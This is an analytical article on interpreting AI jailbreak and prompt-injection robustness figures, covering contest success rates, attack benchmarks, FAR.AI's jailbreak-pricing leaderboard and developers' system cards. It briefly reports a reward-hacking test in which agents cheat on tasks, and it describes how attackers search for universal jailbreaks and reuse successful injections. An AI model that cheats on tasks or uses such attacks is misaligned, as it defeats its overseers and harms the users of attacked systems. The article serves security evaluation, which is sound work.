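A standard list still goes out of date, because attacks and defences change quickly while a static benchmark keeps testing old attacks on old models. Dziemian and colleagues say they hold contests for this reason, and they plan quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

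### What a contest rate depends on

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, in which about 62,000 of participants' 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. In the indirect-injection contest described in the first part, participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and computer use, and 3.2% succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

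The similar overall rates don't mean that agents were equally easy to attack in the two contests, because the models, scenarios, participants and definition of success all changed. In the second contest, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and stay hidden from the user. A program checked the action. In most scenarios, a language model also graded the agent's final message from 0 to 10, and the organisers used a pass mark of 7 from earlier contests without tuning it.

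Even the meaning of "attempt" varies between contests. The injection contest counted each chat as one attempt. For its November 2026 contest, Hazard Hunt, Gray Swan gives a break rate per attempt and describes attempts as user messages. Someone whose jailbreak always works on the tenth message would then have a 10% success rate.

The break rate depends on participants' skill as well as on the models, so a contest that attracts more beginners will make the same models look safer. Next to the Hazard Hunt results, Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 breaks, a break rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke a model. If the others made a third of the attempts, leaving them out would raise the rate to 4.1% without any change in the models.

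Participants also choose how to divide their attempts among scenarios. In the injection contest, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer-use scenarios and 8.9% of the time in tool-use scenarios. Moving 1,000 of the roughly 19,600 attempts on this model from tool use to computer use would have been expected to produce 73 more successes and raise its overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Three models that cannot process images faced no computer-use scenarios, so their rates cover 29 goals instead of 37.

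Reusing a successful attack with small changes also raises the success rate. The organisers removed exact duplicates for each model and goal, but they counted an attack as new if a single word differed. Four people each contributed an entire group of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models.

To guard against uneven effort, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and randomised which model each participant saw first. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and there was no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. These checks make the ranking more credible than the rates. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference between the first and last models, but it could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring models.

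The published error bars don't account for this problem. Success rates were 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding, each with a 95% interval of less than ±0.2 points. Intervals this narrow come from treating each attempt as independent. If rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each type had about 15 scenarios, the gap between tool use and coding would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that coding agents are safer.

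Successful attacks on nearly every model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that even robust models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. That is true of the goals participants had already broken, but the steady rate is weak evidence about the rest, because attackers who keep reusing one weakness would also produce it. On Claude Opus 4.5, participants never broke 24 of the 37 goals.

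They also call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers usually know less. But each rate is an average over all attempts, including beginners' failures and discarded experiments, so a skilled attacker with the same information could exceed it. Reruns of attacks that had already worked succeeded far more often than the contest average on every model.

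### From a contest to a benchmark

Dziemian and colleagues built their benchmark from up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and goal, 2,679 in total. They ran all of them on every model that could process images, and 2,449 on the others. The benchmark's success rate is the share of these attacks that work on the model being tested, and every attack had already worked on at least one model. This rate has no fixed relation to the contest rate, because the benchmark leaves out about 99% of what participants tried.

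The limit of nine reduces the influence of uneven effort, since 500 successes on one goal count no more than nine. But most of the attacks still come from models that are easy to break, and only 44 of the 2,679 (1.6%) come from Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 are the most dangerous on the list and succeeded on 44–81% of tries against every other model, yet they can add at most 1.3 percentage points to any model's average. A benchmark can therefore include rare, strong attacks that hardly affect its scores.

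The benchmark also tests models from the contest on attacks that were selected because they worked on those models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. The 44 attacks found on it during the contest worked again at least half the time, so they account for at least 22 of those successes. Without them, the rate would be 1.7% or lower. Gemini 3 Pro (16%) was added only for the reruns, so the benchmark contains no attacks found on it, which favours it in comparisons with models from the contest.

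Some benchmarks go further and use attacks selected because they work on many models, as the 1,130-attack benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 tests did. Suppose a contest on five models produces 1,000 successful attacks. Of these, 900 work only on the model they were written for, 180 for each model, and 100 work on all five. On the full list, attacks succeed 28% of the time against each model. On a benchmark of the 100 transferable attacks, they succeed 100% of the time. If one developer then trains its model to resist those 100, the benchmark success rate against that model drops to 0%, although the 180 attacks specific to it still work.

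An average over transferable attacks measures how well a model resists attacks that are likely to circulate. This is useful to an operator who is worried about copied attacks, but it does not estimate the chance that a new attack will work or reveal a weakness that only one model has.

On the benchmark from the 2025 contest, nearly all agents failed on most goals within 10 to 100 tries. Those tries came from a selected list of strong attacks, so the result describes an attacker who starts with other people's best work. The contest's 3.4% success rate averages good and bad attacks by all participants. A 3.4% chance per attempt gives a 97% chance of success within 100 attempts, which is close to the benchmark result, but the agreement is misleading because the two figures come from different sets of attacks.

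The selection of attacks can also lower a score. To limit misuse, Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attack texts, all of which worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL and on none of the closed models. A company that tests a closed model with these 95 will probably see a success rate near zero, but that would not show that the model is robust. The researchers will test a model on the full benchmark if asked.

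Companies that sell security products may have the opposite incentive. *FrontierBreach*, an agent benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, presents its high attack success rates on leading models as an advantage. Attacks that work are more informative than attacks that always fail, but a benchmark maker who selects attacks because they succeed will get high average success rates almost regardless of how robust the models are in typical use.

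### What a single attempt can show

The Hazard Tracker's tests of chemical and biological misuse report the "chance of a break within one attempt". This is ASR@k with k = 1, which equals the attempt-level rate if every test item has the same weight. In November 2026, the chemical scores included 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

As with models A and B in the first part, a score of 1.4% can reflect very different risks. If every item had a 1.4% chance of success on each attempt, 100 attempts per item would break 76% of the items. If 1.4% of the items always succeeded and the others never did, 100 attempts would still break only 1.4%. Repeated attempts could even reverse the ranking. Suppose every item has a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra, while on Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the items always work and the rest never do. By the fifth attempt, attackers would have broken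 more items on GPT-6.2 Astra than on Gemini 4 Neon.

A score's precision depends on how many attempts it is based on. One success in 71 attempts and 14 in 1,000 both round to 1.4%. If the attempts are independent, the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 7.6% for 71 attempts and 0.8% to 2.3% for 1,000. Only the second interval would clearly separate the two models.

The tracker is more explicit about its test of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could therefore mean that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

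Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Developers can prepare a model for a public list of attacks, which is a serious problem, and keeping the items private makes this harder. But it also means outsiders can't examine the attacks or repeat them to find out which ones work reliably. Publishing the number of attempts and successes for each item, under a code name, would show how much the successes are concentrated in a few items without revealing the attacks.

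Gray Swan doesn't explain next to the scores why its headline score uses a single attempt. Testing one attempt takes little compute, is easy to keep the same for all 54 models, and doesn't require choosing an attack budget that suits every reader. The score is sensible for comparing how often jailbreaks from this collection work, but not for predicting what a persistent attacker will achieve.

### The price of a reliable jailbreak

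FAR.AI wanted a measure that could compare safeguards across companies. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), criticizes developers for usually comparing a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show whether the new model is secure by any common standard. Reporting a price also fits FAR.AI's assumed attacker, who tries several companies' models and uses the weakest.

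FAR.AI's method has an advantage over average success rates when strong attacks are rare. If one jailbreak in 1,000 works on every request and the rest never work, the average success rate is 0.1%, which looks negligible. FAR.AI's method would report one universal jailbreak and estimate the cost of finding it.

Timm and colleagues calculate two prices. The headline figures, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, divide the money spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The second price is for an attacker who stops at the first one:

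price per attempt × attempts per jailbreak tried × jailbreaks tried per success × redundancy factor.

Each jailbreak that passes the first check on eight requests gets 103 attempts in total. That is the number needed to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a tenth of the jailbreaks pass the first check, the average is about 18 attempts per jailbreak.

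The two prices can differ a lot. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the second method gives $206, while the launch post gives $24, apparently from the simpler calculation. The technical report also doesn't support the post's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counts towards the $58 if it is universal in any one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

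The redundancy factor raises the price when the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. Suppose ten of 1,000 jailbreaks work and all ten combine the same techniques. The factor is then ten, so the price is the same as if only one had worked. But an attacker who tries the 1,000 in random order will reach a working one after 91 tries on average, whether or not the ten are alike. The factor is therefore more useful for estimating how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

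The 75% threshold hides weaker attacks. If each of the 1,500 jailbreaks worked on half of the requests in every domain, the leaderboard would show no universal jailbreaks, the same result as for a model that refused everything. Readers can tell these two cases apart by checking the average success rates by model and domain, which the technical report also plots.

Errors by the automated judge make the threshold stricter than it looks. When Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 600 answers, it wrongly marked 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If the judge missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify. For biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%.

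This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The misses can't be spread evenly, though, because ten expert-made jailbreaks did qualify for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the comparison between models, but they couldn't check this for the most robust ones. People found no real successes among the 200 answers sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

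None of 1,000 random combinations of techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If those combinations were a fair sample, universal jailbreaks make up less than about 0.3% of all combinations by the rule of three. But the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist.

The minimum price of $14,200 comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the calculation gives a minimum only for the average cost of a random search. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending less than $1,500. The minimum is also identical for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to rank them.

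In the sensitivity tests, the models ranked in the same order under every setting, but the prices changed considerably. The median price across domains for Grok 4.5 ranged from about $120 to $925, depending on how many attempts the attacker used for the first check. Requiring a higher success rate even lowered the price, partly because confirming that rate took fewer attempts. The dollar figures are therefore much better for ranking the weaker models than for predicting a real attacker's budget.

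The leaderboard leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers because running them for every jailbreak and request would cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. They wanted to define a minimum that every leading model should meet, so passing shows only that a model resists known techniques.

Measuring the time experts need to jailbreak a model covers adaptive attacks better, but it is harder to standardise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. The institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. The time one expert needs can depend heavily on a lucky idea, so these comparisons need several independent teams.

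### Scores that combine safety and helpfulness

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all the measures so far. Artificial Analysis avoids rewarding this by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The Safety Index draws on five evaluations: four adapt public tests, and the fifth checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques.

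Readers cannot recover the attack success rate from the index alone because it combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.7. A model that refuses 93% and answers 92% gets the same score, although it complies with seven times as many harmful requests. Artificial Analysis also shows refusal rates separately, which are the better figures for judging robustness.

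Even the refusal rate can hide a technique that always works. If jailbreaks made up a fifth of the harmful requests and one technique in ten succeeded every time, the overall refusal rate would fall by only two percentage points. An attacker who knew that technique would have no reason to try the others. Reporting results for each technique would show this weakness.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters, to imitate what a motivated attacker could do with each. A difference between the two groups may therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training. The first version of its test covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so that the score doesn't depend on disputed views about what a model should refuse. The company plans to add more sophisticated attacks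 later.

Another way to separate robustness from ordinary behaviour is to measure both with the same criteria. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that compares a system's safety without attacks to its safety under attack. The difference is a fair estimate of the attacks' effect only if the plain requests get as many tries as the attacks.

### Results for individual attacks

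Reporting results by attack would address clustering more directly than another average. Cisco's *proprietary problems* proposes that organisations publish success rates for each family of attack strategies whenever they release a model. With 20 families tested equally often, an overall rate of 2% could mean that every family works 2% of the time, or that one works 40% of the time and the others never do. A developer would respond very differently to these two results. A family's average can still hide a single strong prompt.

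*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a way to grade individual jailbreaks in November 2026. Each grade would reflect how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The proposal is based on CVSS, a standard severity score for software flaws. One attack that works everywhere could get a high grade even if thousands of others failed. The grade would not show how many attempts it took to find that attack, so it complements a success rate but can't replace one.

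## How to read developers' robustness figures

Developers publish most of their own attack tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 212 pages, according to VentureBeat, and a headline figure such as "0%" may come from one cell in one table. The main examples here are the July 2026 card for Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies have since published cards for newer models, including Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The figures below are therefore examples of how to read a card and don't show which model is the most robust today.

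### What to look for in a card

1. Find the unit. Anthropic's tables have one column for the share of attempts that succeeded and another for the number of scenarios with at least one success. OpenAI's main prompt-injection score is a defence rate averaged over queries to the model, so readers should subtract it from 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96.23%. These scores look close, but attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time on Astra and 3.77% on Sol, which is 18 times as often.
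2. Find the attack budget. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in Anthropic's coding test and ten in the browser test. The column headings are the same, but 13 broken scenarios out of 40 and 11 out of 129 describe very different amounts of effort.
3. Find out where the attacks came from. In the coding test, Shade had learned on an earlier set of models and then attacked the new ones in the same 40 scenarios. It may have missed weaknesses that only the new models have. Earlier Anthropic cards also reported a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.
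4. Check the safeguards and the model's settings. With no added safeguards, extended thinking cut the attack success rate on Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding. In the browser test it raised the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%.
5. Find the judge. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside the simulated environment checks whether the injection worked. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks over several turns, the score depends on whether an answer could meaningfully help with a harmful request, which leaves more room for error.
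6. Look for an interval. Anthropic prints the best attack result in each column in bold and underlines the second-best, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. The same card does give margins for a test of conversations about elections (91% ± 4%, for example). OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks.
7. Compare the published rate within k attempts with 1 − (1 − p)^k, using the published rate for a single attempt as p.

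### Checking for concentrated successes

The last step needs only two published numbers. As in the first part, a published rate well below what the formula predicts suggests that the successes are concentrated in some of the goals.

Attackers can also succeed less often than the formula predicts when their attempts are dependent, for instance when they keep retrying a prompt that has almost no chance of working. They can succeed more often than it predicts if they learn from failures or never repeat a prompt.

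The table's Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The coding and browser results are for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts (k) | Published success within k | Success if all goals were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
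| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 injection benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios | 40 of 129 |
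| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 10 | 9 of 129 scenarios | 12 of 129 |

The Opus 4.5 attack success rates are only slightly below the formula's prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100. This could happen if each attempt had a 7.7% chance of success on 61% of the goals and almost no chance on the rest. The success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 61% for 100, close to the published 63%. A beta distribution matched to the published rates for one and ten attempts would give about 85% for 100. These attacks may therefore have been approaching a ceiling, with more than a third of the goals beyond their reach. Three rounded percentages aren't enough to establish that, and a new kind of attack could succeed on goals where these failed.

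For GPT-5.6 Sol, the published rates would fit a benchmark on which six of the 28 scenarios had a success probability of about 14% and the others had zero. The success rate would then level off at around 22%. The published rates would also fit a less extreme split, but then the success rate would keep rising. Rounding makes the comparison much weaker for Opus 5. A published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the formula gives between 2.2% and 3.7% for 15 attempts, and the published 2.0% is only a little below that range.

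In the coding test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is 45 successes, across 13 scenarios. If these were spread about evenly, attacks on those 13 scenarios would succeed 1.7% of the time. But one scenario could account for 33 of the successes and the other 12 for one each, in which case a developer would want to fix that one first. A reader can't tell which is true without the counts for each scenario.

The two columns can move in opposite directions. For Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, adding probes (safeguards that inspect what the agent reads) lowered the share of successful attack attempts in coding from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from 36 successes to 33, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. That rise was probably due to chance rather than the probes, because most broken scenarios have only a few successes in 200 attempts, so which ones count as broken is a matter of luck.

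A precise percentage can come from a small number of scenarios. VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded, and that success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and eight out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If this test also had 14, the exact 95% confidence interval around 78.6% runs from 49% to 95%. Even if the safeguards changed the outcome in only three scenarios, all for the better, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

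### Two rankings from one browser test

Without added safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded in a similar number of scenarios on both models, 11 on Opus 5 and nine on Sonnet 5. But the share of attempts that succeeded, 3.70% against 0.93%, makes Opus 5 look four times as vulnerable.

The distribution of successes explains this. Opus 5 had about 48 successes in its 11 broken scenarios, so attacks on those scenarios succeeded 44% of the time on average. Sonnet 5 had 12 successes in nine scenarios, or 13%. Any scenario counted as broken after ten attempts has an observed success rate of at least 10%, so some of the true probabilities for Sonnet 5 may be much lower than 13%. Sonnet 5's result is close to what equal probabilities would give, but Opus 5's is far from it.

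The two models thus resemble A and B from the first part. If every scenario on Sonnet 5 had a 0.93% success probability, 200 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 109 of the 129. If attacks on Opus 5 can succeed only in the 11 scenarios where they already have, the number would stay at 11. Both assumptions are extreme, and ten attempts per scenario are too few to test them. Still, an operator who expects persistent attackers shouldn't choose Sonnet 5 because of its attempt-level rate.

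Anthropic calls Sonnet 5 its strongest model in this evaluation without safeguards. Attacks broke 11 scenarios on Opus 5 and nine on Sonnet 5, a difference that is not statistically significant however much the two sets overlap. The strength of the evidence from individual attempts depends on how the 48 successes on Opus 5 are divided among its 11 broken scenarios. The standard error of Opus 5's attack success rate is 1.1 percentage points if they are spread evenly and 1.5 if they are spread as unevenly as possible. The gap between the two models' rates is therefore between 1.8 and 2.5 standard errors, ignoring any gain in precision from pairing the scenarios. Sonnet 5 may well be more robust here, but the bold type makes the result look more certain than it is.

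The table also shows that a model with a good result on one test can still be vulnerable in another. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded 29.7% of the time and broke 71 of 129 scenarios.

### A new benchmark and a smaller budget

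Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 on the earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, go up to 100 attempts, while those for Opus 5 on the new one stop at 15. Anthropic says it switched partly because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible on the old benchmark for several releases, so it no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic also says the new benchmark has more diverse and realistic scenarios, includes computer use through a graphical interface, and gives more signal at lower attempt counts.

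These are good reasons to change the benchmark, but the shorter curve can't replace the longer one. On Opus 4.5, going from ten attempts to 100 nearly doubled the attack success rate and showed where it appeared to level off. The new results don't show whether something similar would happen with Opus 5. The benchmark's size may partly explain why the curve is shorter. It has 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario. If Anthropic ran each attack once, it couldn't directly calculate the success rate within 100 attempts.

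The fall in headline results from 63% in the Opus 4.5 card to 2.0% in the Opus 5 card doesn't measure how much Anthropic improved its models, because the attacks, scenarios and attack budget changed along with the model. The comparison with Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark is much better evidence. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

Even on the same benchmark, very low rates can depend on a handful of attacks. If each attack ran once and the scenarios had equal numbers of attacks, a rate of 0.2% would mean about two successes among the 1,130 attacks. One more success in a different scenario would add about 1.3 percentage points to the success rate within 15 attempts, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%). Anthropic describes Opus 5 as the most robust model it evaluated on this benchmark, but under these assumptions a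 single attack could have reversed the order. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to attribute to chance.

How large that gap looks depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic describes Sol as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked, which is correct for 15 attempts (20.0% against 2.0%). For a single attempt, the ratio is about 16, though it could be anywhere from 12 to 21 because the rates are rounded. A ratio between two success rates therefore needs to be reported with the number of attempts, as the rates do.

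Another difference is that Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. Such safeguards could have made the competitors' models look more robust than they are on their own, so this difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta figures can be compared with

In February 2026, Anthropic broke down its results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards, which VentureBeat presented as unusual among AI developers. OpenAI's best-known figures are still single scores. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 97.13% of indirect ones. Cross argues that the lower score matters more for agents because they process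 untrusted material.

The 97.13% figure has the same weakness as the Hazard Tracker's single-attempt scores. With 100 independent attempts, an attacker could achieve between 2.9% and about 95% of the goals, depending on how concentrated the successes are on particular goals. OpenAI also measures per query, which adds uncertainty if one attack can take several queries.

OpenAI, however, no longer publishes only single scores. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test in which automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI plots the defender's success rate against the attacker's budget, and the defence counts as successful only if it withstands every attempt. This rate is 100% minus ASR@k, so readers can compare the curve with the one that equal probabilities would give, in the usual way. In a Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 adds that GPT-6 Sol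 and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna both did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget in this test.

The Astra card also gives results on a Gray Swan injection benchmark for one, ten and 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had reported 20.0% for Sol with the same number of attempts. OpenAI used a longer list of 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the contest, which probably explains much of the difference between the two Sol figures. The two companies may also have tested Sol with different safeguards.

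This makes it unsafe to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. Sol's results suggest that OpenAI tested Astra on a harder list of attacks, which would raise its rate. But OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, which would lower it, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Nobody can correct for both differences using the published totals. Comparisons within a single card are safer. For older models, the newest card is the better source, because OpenAI warns that its comparison values may come from later versions of those models.

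Astra's improvement over Sol also looks larger on OpenAI's internal test than on an external one. Astra's attack success rate was an eighteenth of Sol's on OpenAI's own indirect-injection test, but about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's benchmark. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models to resist injections and to test them, so the larger improvement may partly reflect training against that attacker. The tests also report different statistics, one a success rate per query and the other a success rate within 15 attempts.

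OpenAI takes some care over this problem in its test of fixed jailbreaks, where half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. The test still puts older models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had its attackers write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the older models' low refusal rates don't represent ordinary use.

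Both companies are also retiring tests that have become too easy for their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives the saturation of common robustness tests as one reason for building a stronger attacker, and the Astra card drops two older injection tests for the same reason. Replacing a saturated test is sensible, but it means new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A developer could connect the two sets of results by running both the old and new tests for one release.

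The result that Damianakis and Psounis cite for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the opposite gap, since it lacks an attempt-level success rate. The general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The average success probability per attempt could be anywhere from 0.34%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable, to 40%, if every attempt succeeds in the weak ones. An operator would also need the attempt-level rate to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

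Anthropic's comparison also includes Meta's Muse Spark, which was the most robust model from another developer, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Because this result comes from a competitor's test, it doesn't show how Meta itself reports robustness. But it is easier to compare with the Claude and GPT results than a figure from a separate Meta test would be, because all the models faced the same attacks.

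### When no attack succeeds

Anthropic reported no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. As calculated earlier, this result is still compatible with the same attacker breaking up to 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts, although The Decoder covered it under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

The zero also reflects auto mode more than Opus 5. Auto mode combines probes on what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With thinking on, it reduced the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one on Opus 4.8 and from 71 to none on Mythos 5. Without safeguards, both models were far less robust than Opus 5, but with auto mode on, the test can't distinguish the three. For an operator who uses Opus 5 in other software without these safeguards, the 11 broken scenarios are the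 relevant result. The zero is more relevant to users of Anthropic's own Cowork product, which always runs at least the probes.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the professional red-teamers who supplied the attacks had a chance to adapt them to auto mode. This matters because defences that stop static attacks often fail against adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed.

A commissioned test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios with ten runs each. A researcher later found a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because, by the usual calculation, the original test could rule out only that its own attacks would succeed in more than about 4% of similar scenarios, and a new targeted attack is not a random draw from those scenarios.

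The researcher's percentage is uncertain. Six successes in ten tries, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. But a reader can conclude that the weakness existed without knowing the precise rate. It would also be a mistake to average the new attack with the 720 failures.

Earlier 0% results have also not held up in new tests. VentureBeat reported a 0% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, without safeguards. In the coding test in Anthropic's July card, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.0% of the time with thinking and 17.4% without. Opus 4.8 may be less robust than Opus 4.6, or the later test may have used a stronger attacker and harder scenarios. Either way, a reader in February could not safely have concluded that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for coding agents.

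PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is true, the model gets a perfect score on every other known benchmark, and those scores depend on the attacks in the benchmarks as well as the model's robustness.

A zero for a complete product can also hide the failure of one of its layers. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested how versions of the model responded to requests for help with evading safety screening. All versions with production safeguards refused every request. But an early version rarely refused when its separate biological classifiers were switched off, so the protection came almost entirely from the classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without them. Testing only the complete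 product would have shown no difference between the two versions, although the early one had little other protection if an attacker got past the classifiers.

### "No universal jailbreak found"

Claims about universal jailbreaks are harder to interpret than reported attack success rates of zero because developers usually don't say how many attempts were made. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. It thinks some probably exist for any deep learning model, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

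Four private red-teaming organisations tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak must get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the model must still perform the relevant tasks well, since some jailbreaks make a model less capable. A jailbreak that failed either test would not appear in the result, even if it produced some harmful answers.

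OpenAI did find new jailbreaks in its own searches that got the model to help develop software exploits, and then added countermeasures. A reader who saw only the sentence about the four organisations could easily miss this. Because of the countermeasures, the final system differs from the one in which OpenAI found the weaknesses, so a retest should include new variations of those attacks as well as the originals.

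The four organisations' failure is stronger evidence because they had better access than ordinary users, including information about which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. But if each organisation counts as one independent search, four failures are still compatible with a 53% chance that a fifth organisation with similar skill and time would succeed. Thousands of attempts by each organisation wouldn't change this calculation much if those attempts all followed the same few ideas.

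OpenAI reports that part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent graphics processors, not counting the models that wrote the attacks. That is a large search, but readers can't estimate the chance that it missed a jailbreak without knowing how varied the attacks were. OpenAI's attackers could also see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Outside attackers can't, so they might need more computing to find the same jailbreak, or less if they have a better idea.

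A model can have no universal jailbreak and still answer some harmful requests. In a separate test for the same card, SecureBio sent Astra's complete system a set of biology requests and marked some as ones it should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of these, so about one in six got through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. The test measured refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks. Some of Astra's answers may have carried little risk, since SecureBio has noted that the risk varies a lot among answers counted as non-refusals.

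When someone claims to have found a jailbreak, the dispute is often about whether the outputs count as a successful attack. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that a wider review of recent usage found no evidence of anyone bypassing the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

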